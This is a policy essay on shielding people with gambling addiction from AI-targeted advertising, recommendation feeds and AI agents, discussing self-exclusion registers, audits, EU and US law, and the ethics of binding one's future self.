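If every advertiser has to guess which searches come from people in trouble, some will guess badly. A platform could instead label each gambling advertisement once and exclude it from every auction to show ads to a flagged person. The label would have to cover advertisements from affiliates, paid tipsters and prediction markets. The platform also shouldn't use the flag for anything else, such as targeting loan advertisements.

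A social feed needs a wider rule, because a tipster's video may not count as an advertisement. For flagged people, the platform could stop recommending posts whose main purpose is to get viewers to bet, and stop treating past interest in those posts as a reason to show more. Football clips would stay in the feed, and so could a documentary about addiction, at least if the person had searched for it. Borderline posts would cause disputes, but leaving out a few too many would do the user little harm.

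AI agents can act as well as recommend. For someone who has chosen the "no access" level, an agent would have to:

- leave gambling, and products tied to it, out of its suggestions
- refuse to open a betting account, deposit money or place a bet until the exclusion ends
- choose the next-best offer if the cheapest one comes with casino credit
- keep the declaration from sellers and other agents unless they need it and are under the same duty
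- carry on helping with everything else

The recovering gambler who is £300 short on his rent would still get ideas for raising the money, but they would not include the bookmaker's introductory offer. If his agent passed part of a job to another agent, it would have to pass on the restriction but not the reason. A shopping agent would need only the instruction "No offers that include gambling credit", which plenty of people without an addiction might also give.

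### Proxies, inferences and direct requests

Even without the flag, a company's models can reach the same people through data that stand in for the weakness, such as late-night visits to betting sites. A rule about results would therefore work better than a ban on particular kinds of data. For example, it could require that flagged people see no gambling advertisements, and no more advertisements for high-cost loans than similar people without the flag.

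Many people with an addiction will never declare it, so a system will often have to infer it. Australia's new law requires betting companies to act on such inferences. According to Senet, they must look for signs such as rising spending, several deposits in one session, betting at unusual hours and failed deposits, and must stop sending inducements to customers who seem at risk. AI companies also use inferences to protect users. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise and support people in distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025).

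Because an inference may be wrong, companies should use it only to withhold a promotion or offer help, not to refuse an ordinary service. They should never use it to sell. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American privacy group, would stop companies from using people's chats to target advertisements at them, and would limit the use of chats and personal data for profiling. These rules would protect people who had never declared a weakness, without requiring a list.

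If a flagged user asks for a casino, the agent should decline to name one, explain that it is following the user's own earlier request, and say when and how the exclusion ends. A long lecture would probably send the person to another service. Whether the agent may quote tonight's odds depends on the level of exclusion the user chose at sign-up. Some users will say they are asking for a friend. The agent can't check this, but it can still decline, because a real friend could ask directly.

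Someone who wants help with a gambling addiction needs an agent that will talk freely about gambling. The agent may also have to visit a betting site to close an account. Capable models can usually distinguish these requests from a request for a casino. A request for help winning back last night's losses combines the two, so the agent should help the person deal with the debt without helping them gamble.

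### Leaving the register

Gambling registers usually hold people to a minimum term, and some add a delay before an exclusion ends. Both rules make sense for a block on AI agents placing bets, because someone with an urge to gamble could otherwise lift the block in seconds. The case for a long lock is weaker for advertisements, because someone who sees them again still has to decide to gamble. For some people, though, seeing them is a serious risk.

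Leaving the register may also reveal that a person's resolve is weakening, because platforms would see their flag disappear. Australia's three-month ban on sending inducements to people who leave BetStop addresses a similar danger. An AI register could keep sending the flag for a random period after the exclusion ended, and platforms could delete the person's gambling-related history before showing them any gambling advertisements. The person would then start from roughly the same position as someone who had never shown an interest in gambling.

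### An audit with matched accounts

Auditors could test a platform using sets of three accounts with the same age, town and type of phone. They would use two of the accounts to visit betting sites on the same schedule, and give the flag to one of those two at random. The third would have no flag and no gambling history. For a month, the auditors would record every advertisement and recommended post shown to each account, and ask the platform's chatbot the same questions from all three.

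The flagged account should see no gambling advertisements. It should also see no more advertisements for loans or unlicensed casinos than the unflagged account with the same gambling history, because seeing more would suggest that someone was using the flag to find targets. Comparing that unflagged account with the one that has no gambling history shows whether the platform reacts to visits to betting sites at all. If both see the same advertisements, there was no targeting for the flag to stop, so a lack of gambling advertisements on the flagged account is weak evidence that the flag works.

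The auditor would need thousands of advertisements. If the flagged accounts receive 3,000 and none are for gambling, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). If 2% of 10,000 advertisements on unflagged accounts are for loans, compared with 3% of 10,000 on flagged ones, the gap of 100 advertisements is more than four times the variation of about 22 that chance would typically cause. Both calculations assume that the advertisements are independent, but each account tends to get the same ones repeatedly, so a real audit would need more.

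Auditors couldn't test a chatbot only by comparing how it treats flagged and unflagged accounts, because a chatbot that suggests a bookmaker's offer to everyone short of rent money would pass. They would also need a list of things that a flagged account must never receive.

Platforms may detect test accounts, and a month of scripted browsing doesn't look much like a record of years of real losses. Auditors could also ask volunteers on the register to record the advertisements they see. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes detection methods that require access to the platform's models and to data showing which users are vulnerable, and notes that outside researchers usually have neither. A law creating the register could give its regulator access to both.

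The ASA's AI system already scans about 10,000 paid online advertisements from licensed gambling companies each month, according to Osborne Clarke's *Offside*. It can find advertisements with unlawful content, but checking who received them takes something like the matched accounts.

### How many people a register might protect

A rough estimate of coverage, the share of people with problem gambling whom the register would protect, multiplies four shares:

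coverage = enrolled × matched × complying × not displaced

"Matched" is the share of enrolled people whom services recognise. "Complying" is the share of matched people for whom services then follow the register's rules. "Not displaced" is the share of that last group who don't encounter the same harm on a service outside the register. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High |
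|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| Matched | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Complying | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Not displaced | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage | 0.5% | 6.7% | 31% |

The enrolment figures come from data on gambling self-exclusion, and the other figures are guesses. The 5% is the German estimate for people with a current gambling disorder, and the 15% comes from the pooled population surveys. The 38% comes from the Swedish panel, where 75 of the 198 people who scored 8 or more had self-excluded. It is probably too high for the general population.

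A low compliance figure is plausible. *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (Swansea University, 2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling sites were breaking data protection law, though that is not the same as advertising to people on a register. *Dabble Pays AU$1.07m After Marketing to 165 Australians Who Had Self-Excluded* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Australian betting app Dabble left 157 registered people's accounts open and sent 839 messages to self-excluded people, despite its direct duty to obey BetStop. Social media companies may be no better. Open Rights Group says that thousands of people in Britain have asked Meta to stop profiling them for advertising and that Meta has not fulfilled the requests.

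Low enrolment limits coverage most. In the middle case, perfect compliance would raise coverage from 6.7% to 9.6%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 13.4%. Even if matching and compliance were perfect and nobody met the same harm elsewhere, the register would protect only 15% of people with problem gambling. The estimate somewhat understates the benefit because it counts protection as all or nothing. Someone whose feed applies the flag but whose chatbot does not is still better off than before.

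### Open-weight models, foreign services and logged-out use

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A register could bind a company that offers such a model to the public, but when someone runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to bind. The developer could train the model not to recommend casinos to people who mention self-excluding, but users can retrain it to undo this. An unlicensed casino could also build a sales agent on such a model, and no AI provider would be able to cut it off.

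Kai Cantwell, who heads the industry group Responsible Wagering Australia, has warned that no opt-out reaches illegal offshore betting, according to Michael West Media. He is largely right about the betting companies themselves, but RPC's *UK Gambling Commission warns social media platforms over illegal gambling ads* reports that such companies also advertise on social media, and governments can enforce rules against the big platforms. A suppression duty would therefore protect more people if it covered every gambling advertisement a platform carries, including those from unlicensed companies. It would still be hard to enforce an opt-out against a foreign chatbot company with no staff or revenue in the country.

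A platform can't check a visitor against a list if it doesn't know who the visitor is. Australia's triple lock deals with this by barring betting advertisements to people who haven't logged in. A chatbot could follow the same rule and recommend casinos only to logged-in adults who haven't opted out. This would inconvenience some people who want a legal place to bet, but they could log in. Podcasts are harder, as The Weekly Cybers points out, because presenters sometimes read betting advertisements aloud as part of the show. The distributor would need a second version of the episode without the advertisement, and a way to tell which listeners should get it.

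## Opt-out or protection by default: the law and the arguments

A register matters less where the law already forbids companies to exploit people's weaknesses, whether or not those people have registered. The European Union has a broad ban of this kind, but it doesn't mention addiction.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

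Someone with a gambling addiction has to qualify through one of the listed causes, and disability looks the most promising. The Act uses the definition in EU accessibility law, which covers long-term mental impairments that may hinder a person's full participation in society. Gambling disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis and can last for years, so a severe case might meet that definition. But many people on gambling registers have no diagnosis, and no court seems to have settled the question. In the United States, Congress excluded compulsive gambling from the Americans with Disabilities Act.

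Debt offers another route, since the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accept that over-indebtedness, even if temporary, may count as a specific economic situation. A man who has gambled himself deep into debt may therefore qualify, but one who is still gambling away his savings probably doesn't, so this protection may come only after the damage is done. The guidelines leave out loneliness because anyone can experience it. They also don't bind the courts. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say and that regulators must assess each case separately.

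Material distortion does not have to be intended, so an advertising system that finds addicted people just by maximising deposits could break the law through its effects. But those effects are hard to prove, because a man who visits betting sites every night might have deposited money without the advertisement. The best evidence would come from a company's own experiments. If 2% of users deposit after seeing an offer and 0.5% of similar users deposit without it, the offer accounts for about three-quarters of the deposits among those who saw it, though nobody can tell which ones.

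The harm must be significant, which, under the Act's preamble, includes serious damage to health or finances that builds up over time. A year of gambling losses might therefore qualify, though a single lost £10 bet wouldn't. The word "exploit" could be a bigger obstacle, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same list of casinos may ruin an addicted user without exploiting anything about him. The preamble also protects ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

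Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised an earlier draft for treating certain groups as vulnerable and assuming that everyone else could resist. She argued that machine learning is dangerous because it can find one person's particular weaknesses and adapt to their responses. The draft also covered only physical and psychological harm. Lawmakers have since added financial harm, vulnerability due to economic situation, and the vulnerabilities of individuals as well as groups, but the weakness must still come from a listed cause. Cohen's main objection therefore still applies to a solvent gambler without a recognised disability.

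Article 5(1)(a), the neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, protects everyone, so an addicted person doesn't have to fit a category. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. It seems to apply more clearly to a companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving than to a truthful bonus offer sent during a relapse.

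Cohen would probably count both as manipulation, because she defines it by a hidden intention to influence. A quit-smoking app can openly use peer pressure to pursue a goal its user shares. A gambler can see the bonus offer without knowing that a model timed it for when he was likely to give in. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this reasoning.

### Other European protections

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, including data about health. Targeting ads using a field marked "gambling addict" would probably break this rule. A score for how likely someone is to deposit money is harder to classify. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, which helps the argument that a record of late-night betting is health data. A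 platform would reply that most people who visit betting sites have no disorder.

European data protection law also gives people the right to object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop using their data for that marketing or related profiling. Britain kept this right after leaving the EU. People don't have to give a reason, so they can object without declaring an addiction. But they have to object to each company separately, and Meta's reported failure to act on thousands of British objections suggests the right can be hard to enforce.

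Another rule restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Cohen cites guidance from European data protection authorities that targeted advertising may count as such a decision if it uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. But explicit consent lifts the restriction, and people give consent on screens they barely read. In Britain, under the Court of Appeal's ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre*, a gambler's addiction is irrelevant to whether he consented.

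EU consumer law comes closer to covering addiction than any of these. In judging whether a sales practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. It is difficult to prove that the trader knew of a weakness if a model only inferred it. If the company had checked a self-exclusion register, the customer's entry would prove that it knew, so a register could strengthen this law without any new prohibition.

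The planned Digital Fairness Act may close some of the gaps. In 2025, the European Commission consulted on addictive design and on personalised marketing that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so the final wording could change a great deal.

### The American bills

The most detailed American proposal is the *SAFE Bet Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), sponsored by Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would allow sports betting only in states whose programmes meet federal standards. It would also create a national self-exclusion list, so that one request would cover every participating state. People could also use the system to set betting limits.

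Before accepting more than $1,000 in bets from someone in 24 hours, or $10,000 in 30 days, a company would have to check that the person could afford it. It could either confirm that the proposed deposit was no more than 30% of the person's monthly income, or ask whether an ordinary lender would make them an unsecured loan for that amount. Unlike the British financial risk assessment, the first test considers income, but it applies to the proposed deposit rather than the monthly total. Someone earning $4,000 a month could pass the test ten times in a month with deposits of $1,200 and spend three times their income. States would need to count earlier deposits to prevent this.

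The bill would stop sports betting companies from using AI to track a person's bets, target offers at individuals, or create gambling products such as microbets, which are bets on small events within a game. It would also forbid marketing that recklessly or purposely targets people with gambling problems. These rules would protect people whether or not they joined the national list.

The ban on tracking would make it harder for companies to notice that someone is in trouble, because they need to track bets to do so. *The SAFE Bet Act*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, describes using AI to track habits and offer individualised promotions as a single banned practice, but the bill lists the two separately and makes no exception for detecting harm. Australia's new law, by contrast, requires betting companies to look for signs of harm. It would be better to allow detection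 but ban the commercial use of its results, provided that auditors could check what companies did with them.

The bill doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a company might argue that a simple rule, such as "send a bonus after three losses", isn't AI and falls outside the ban. Banning personalised inducements regardless of the software that produced them would avoid that dispute. The bill also regulates only sports betting companies, so a social media company could still train its feed to choose who sees a betting advertisement, and a chatbot could still recommend a casino.

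*Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legislation tracker from GamblingHarm.org, describes similar proposals in several states. None of the bills below seems to have become law by December 2026, and little time remains to pass any of them.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Bet Act, federal | AI tracking, individual offers and AI-made bets | Pending in late 2025; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
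| New York S5537 and A4279A | Push notifications and texts from betting apps | Pending in late 2025; lapse at the end of 2026 unless passed |
| New York A8916 | AI used by online betting companies for tracking and advertising | Pending in late 2025; lapses at the end of 2026 unless passed |
| Illinois SB 2398 | AI tracking, offers aimed at individuals or groups, and AI-made bets | Stalled in 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
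| Illinois HB 1565 | Collecting data to predict how someone will gamble | Stalled in 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

The Illinois data bill would act earliest, because without the data a company can't make the predictions it would use to train a model. But the bill could also block the data needed to detect harm. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A ban on texts from betting apps would be less exposed to such challenges, as it needn't mention AI.

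### Three possible rules

Lawmakers could let people opt out of personalised gambling advertisements, allow the advertisements only for people who opt in, or ban them. The table compares these rules on a platform with 100,000 adult users, 2.4% of whom have problem gambling. The assumed opt-out rate among people with problem gambling is 15%, the same as for gambling self-exclusion. The opt-in rates, 40% for people with problem gambling and 10% for everyone else, are invented. Everyone who opts in wants the advertisements, at least at that moment.

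| Rule | People with problem gambling who are protected | Other people who want the advertisements but can't get them |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 360 of 2,400 | 0 |
| Off unless the person opts in | 1,440 of 2,400 | 0 |
| Ban | 2,400 of 2,400 | 9,760 |

Switching the advertisements off by default protects four times as many people as an opt-out, and anyone who wants to see them can still opt in. But people with gambling problems may be the most eager to do so. In this example, 9% of those who opt in have problem gambling, almost four times the share among all users, so the opt-in list would be valuable to anyone looking for people who lose heavily. The platform would have to avoid rewarding people for opting in, and stop showing the advertisements to anyone who later self-excluded.

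Britain already uses an opt-in for part of gambling marketing. Since May 2025, online gambling companies have had to let customers choose which products they want to hear about, and whether by email, text or another channel. The rule covers messages a company sends its own customers, but not what a social feed shows them.

#### The case for letting people opt out

An opt-out respects people's own account of what they find hard to resist. A company doesn't have to guess who is addicted, so nobody is labelled an addict without asking to be, and people who enjoy betting offers still get them. Vaughan Lewis, a consultant to the Betting and Gaming Council, made a version of this argument to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry follow-up* (2026), he described himself as an enthusiastic gambler,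 objected to restrictions that treat every gambler as if they were being harmed, and warned against removing individual responsibility.

An opt-out is also easier to defend in American courts. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. In 1999 it ruled that a federal ban on broadcasting casino advertisements couldn't apply to stations in Louisiana, where the gambling was legal. Free speech law protects a company much less when a person has asked not to hear from it than when the government stops it from speaking to anyone.

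#### The public health reply

The main objection to an opt-out is that it puts the greatest burden on the people least able to act. They have to recognise the weakness, learn that the register exists and sign up, often while ashamed or in debt. People who underestimate their present bias see no reason to do any of this. About six in seven people with problem gambling have never self-excluded, and it would be odd to treat that as a considered choice to let companies exploit them.

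Cohen makes a related argument that consent rules based on notices and choices assume an independent, rational person who can foresee how companies will use data. She points out that other people's choices can affect even someone who guards their data carefully, because companies can use a model trained on people who share a lot to infer things about someone who shares little. Opting out therefore can't give a person full control unless the rule also limits what companies infer.

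Both sides appeal to autonomy, but as an objection to regulation it is strongest against involuntary exclusion, which stops a man from betting when he hasn't asked for a ban. It is weakest against a ban on exploitation, because a man can still bet whenever he likes if a company stops timing bonuses to his worst evenings, so he loses little autonomy.

This favours using all three rules, each for a different purpose. The law could prohibit companies from exploiting an addiction, declared or inferred. Platforms could switch off personalised gambling advertisements by default. An opt-out register would handle stricter restrictions that only some people want, such as an AI agent that refuses to place bets. The default would not require labelling anyone, since everyone would start with the same protection. Defining exploitation would remain difficult, and regulators would still need to test for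 it.

### The argument over banning gambling advertising

In Britain, a cross-party House of Lords committee proposed a much broader prohibition on 17 September 2026. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. The committee reasoned that a ban would reduce demand, so fewer people would gamble and fewer would develop problems. It accepted that this would shrink the industry. The UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026) adds that the committee would exempt betting advertisements at horse and greyhound tracks and wanted the government to assess the risk of lottery advertising separately. Partridge's *ADPH welcomes House of Lords report* (2026) reports that the Association of Directors of Public Health welcomed the committee's report.

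Grainne Hurst, who heads the Betting and Gaming Council, called the report "deeply misguided". Bjoerck (2026) sets out the critics' complaints in *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*. The critics question a survey the committee used, and say the committee should have waited to see how the industry's self-imposed limits would work. They also object that the committee discounted the risk from illegal sites because of what state-run gambling monopolies told it.

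The dispute over the survey is about how many people have a gambling problem. The committee put the number at 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain. Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners told its inquiry that the Health Survey for England implied about 350,000, though he agreed that either figure was serious. If the lower number is correct, the benefits of a ban would be smaller, but the number is not evidence about whether advertising causes harm.

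Hurst quoted the government's 2023 policy paper, which found a link between advertising and taking part in gambling but little evidence that advertising causes gambling harm. The committee answered that there is "no evidence for the safety of gambling advertising". They disagree partly about whether advertising must be proved harmful or proved safe. If advertising brings more people into gambling, and some of them come to harm, a causal link is likely, but the size of the effect matters to anyone weighing a ban against the cost to sport and broadcasters.

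Lewis told the inquiry that companies advertise mainly to take customers from each other, and that gambling spending per adult had fallen by 15% in real terms over ten years. But spending might have fallen further without advertising. And if advertising only moved customers between licensed companies, a ban would cost those companies no revenue overall and save them the roughly £1.1 billion a year that Hurst estimates they spend on advertising.

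The industry's better argument is that unlicensed operators would keep advertising. Hurst estimated that they spend £800–900 million a year on it. If a ban stopped only licensed companies, total advertising would fall by more than half, but almost all of what remained would come from companies that don't check Gamstop. Self-excluded people would see fewer gambling ads, but most of those left would lead to sites that would let them bet. The committee was unconvinced that a ban would push customers to the illegal market, and also wanted stronger action against illegal operators.

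The government rejected the proposed ban on gambling advertising in November. *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports the government's view that a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make licensed companies harder to tell from illegal ones. Supporters of a ban would reply that the lack of targeting is an advantage because it protects people whom nobody has identified as at risk. The government did agree to seek a change to the Gambling Act 2005, which limits ministers' powers over online gambling advertisements. That change could eventually allow default protections online without a complete ban. Longley (2026), in *Where does the UK gambling ad ban campaign go from here?*, expects campaigners to treat the decision as a setback and continue.

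The arcade trade body Bacta wants the government to consider strengthening existing tools, including those that block direct marketing to self-excluded people, before it introduces broad restrictions. Better blocking would help people who have signed up, but it can't replace a ban's effect on the majority of people with gambling problems, who haven't.

### Whose wish counts

Even when someone has signed up, a company that enforces the request has to refuse what the person wants now. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers one reason to do so. It describes an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When a betting site refuses a gambler like this, it supports his own wish to resist. But the site can't distinguish him from someone who has calmly changed his mind.

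People may be no calmer when they sign up for a ban than when they later want to gamble. Gamstop's registrations rise just after England matches, and someone who chooses a lifetime ban the morning after a loss may be acting as much from panic as from reflection. This is a good reason to let people register at once but reconsider the length of the ban later.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case. A young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit, but fears that age will change his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Parfit suggests that she might see the middle-aged man as a different person who can't release her from the promise. But if the later self is like a different person, binding him starts to look like controlling somebody else, which is harder to justify. The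 gambler's case is easier in one respect, because his urge may pass by morning, whereas the nobleman's new opinions may be as settled as his old ones.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free to give it up. Someone who accepts a lifetime gambling ban gives up far less freedom, and the ban may protect the money their other choices depend on. Mill's objection is stronger if the ban applies across every AI service. A woman who registers at 19 may be a sports journalist at 40 and need an assistant that can discuss odds. Missouri's list was once permanent, but the state now lets people apply to leave after five years, which seems sensible.

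#### Telling an urge from a change of mind

A scheme could require people to confirm several times that they want to leave. Suppose a man wants to leave only when he has an urge to gamble, which happens on one day in ten, and he applies once a month on such a day. If he must confirm once, a week later, he has about a 72% chance of getting out within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). If he must confirm on three separate occasions, a week apart, the chance falls to about 1%. Someone who has really changed her mind, and would confirm on 95% of days, has an 86% chance of leaving on her first attempt.

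These figures depend on his urges being independent, but real ones probably cluster around paydays or tournaments, so the confirmations would need to be further apart. Someone could also confirm without thinking again. Even so, repeated confirmation seems fairer than a permanent ban, because it responds to what the person keeps wanting. It would work best after a minimum term, and a company that profits from the person's return should never make the decision.

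How easily someone can lift a restriction should also depend on what it does. A filter on conversation can be easier to lift than a block on placing bets, since the filter may get in the way of work or ordinary talk about sport. A ban on exploitation needs no opt-out, because someone who decides to gamble again may want a betting account and tonight's odds, but has no reason to want offers timed for when they are least able to refuse.
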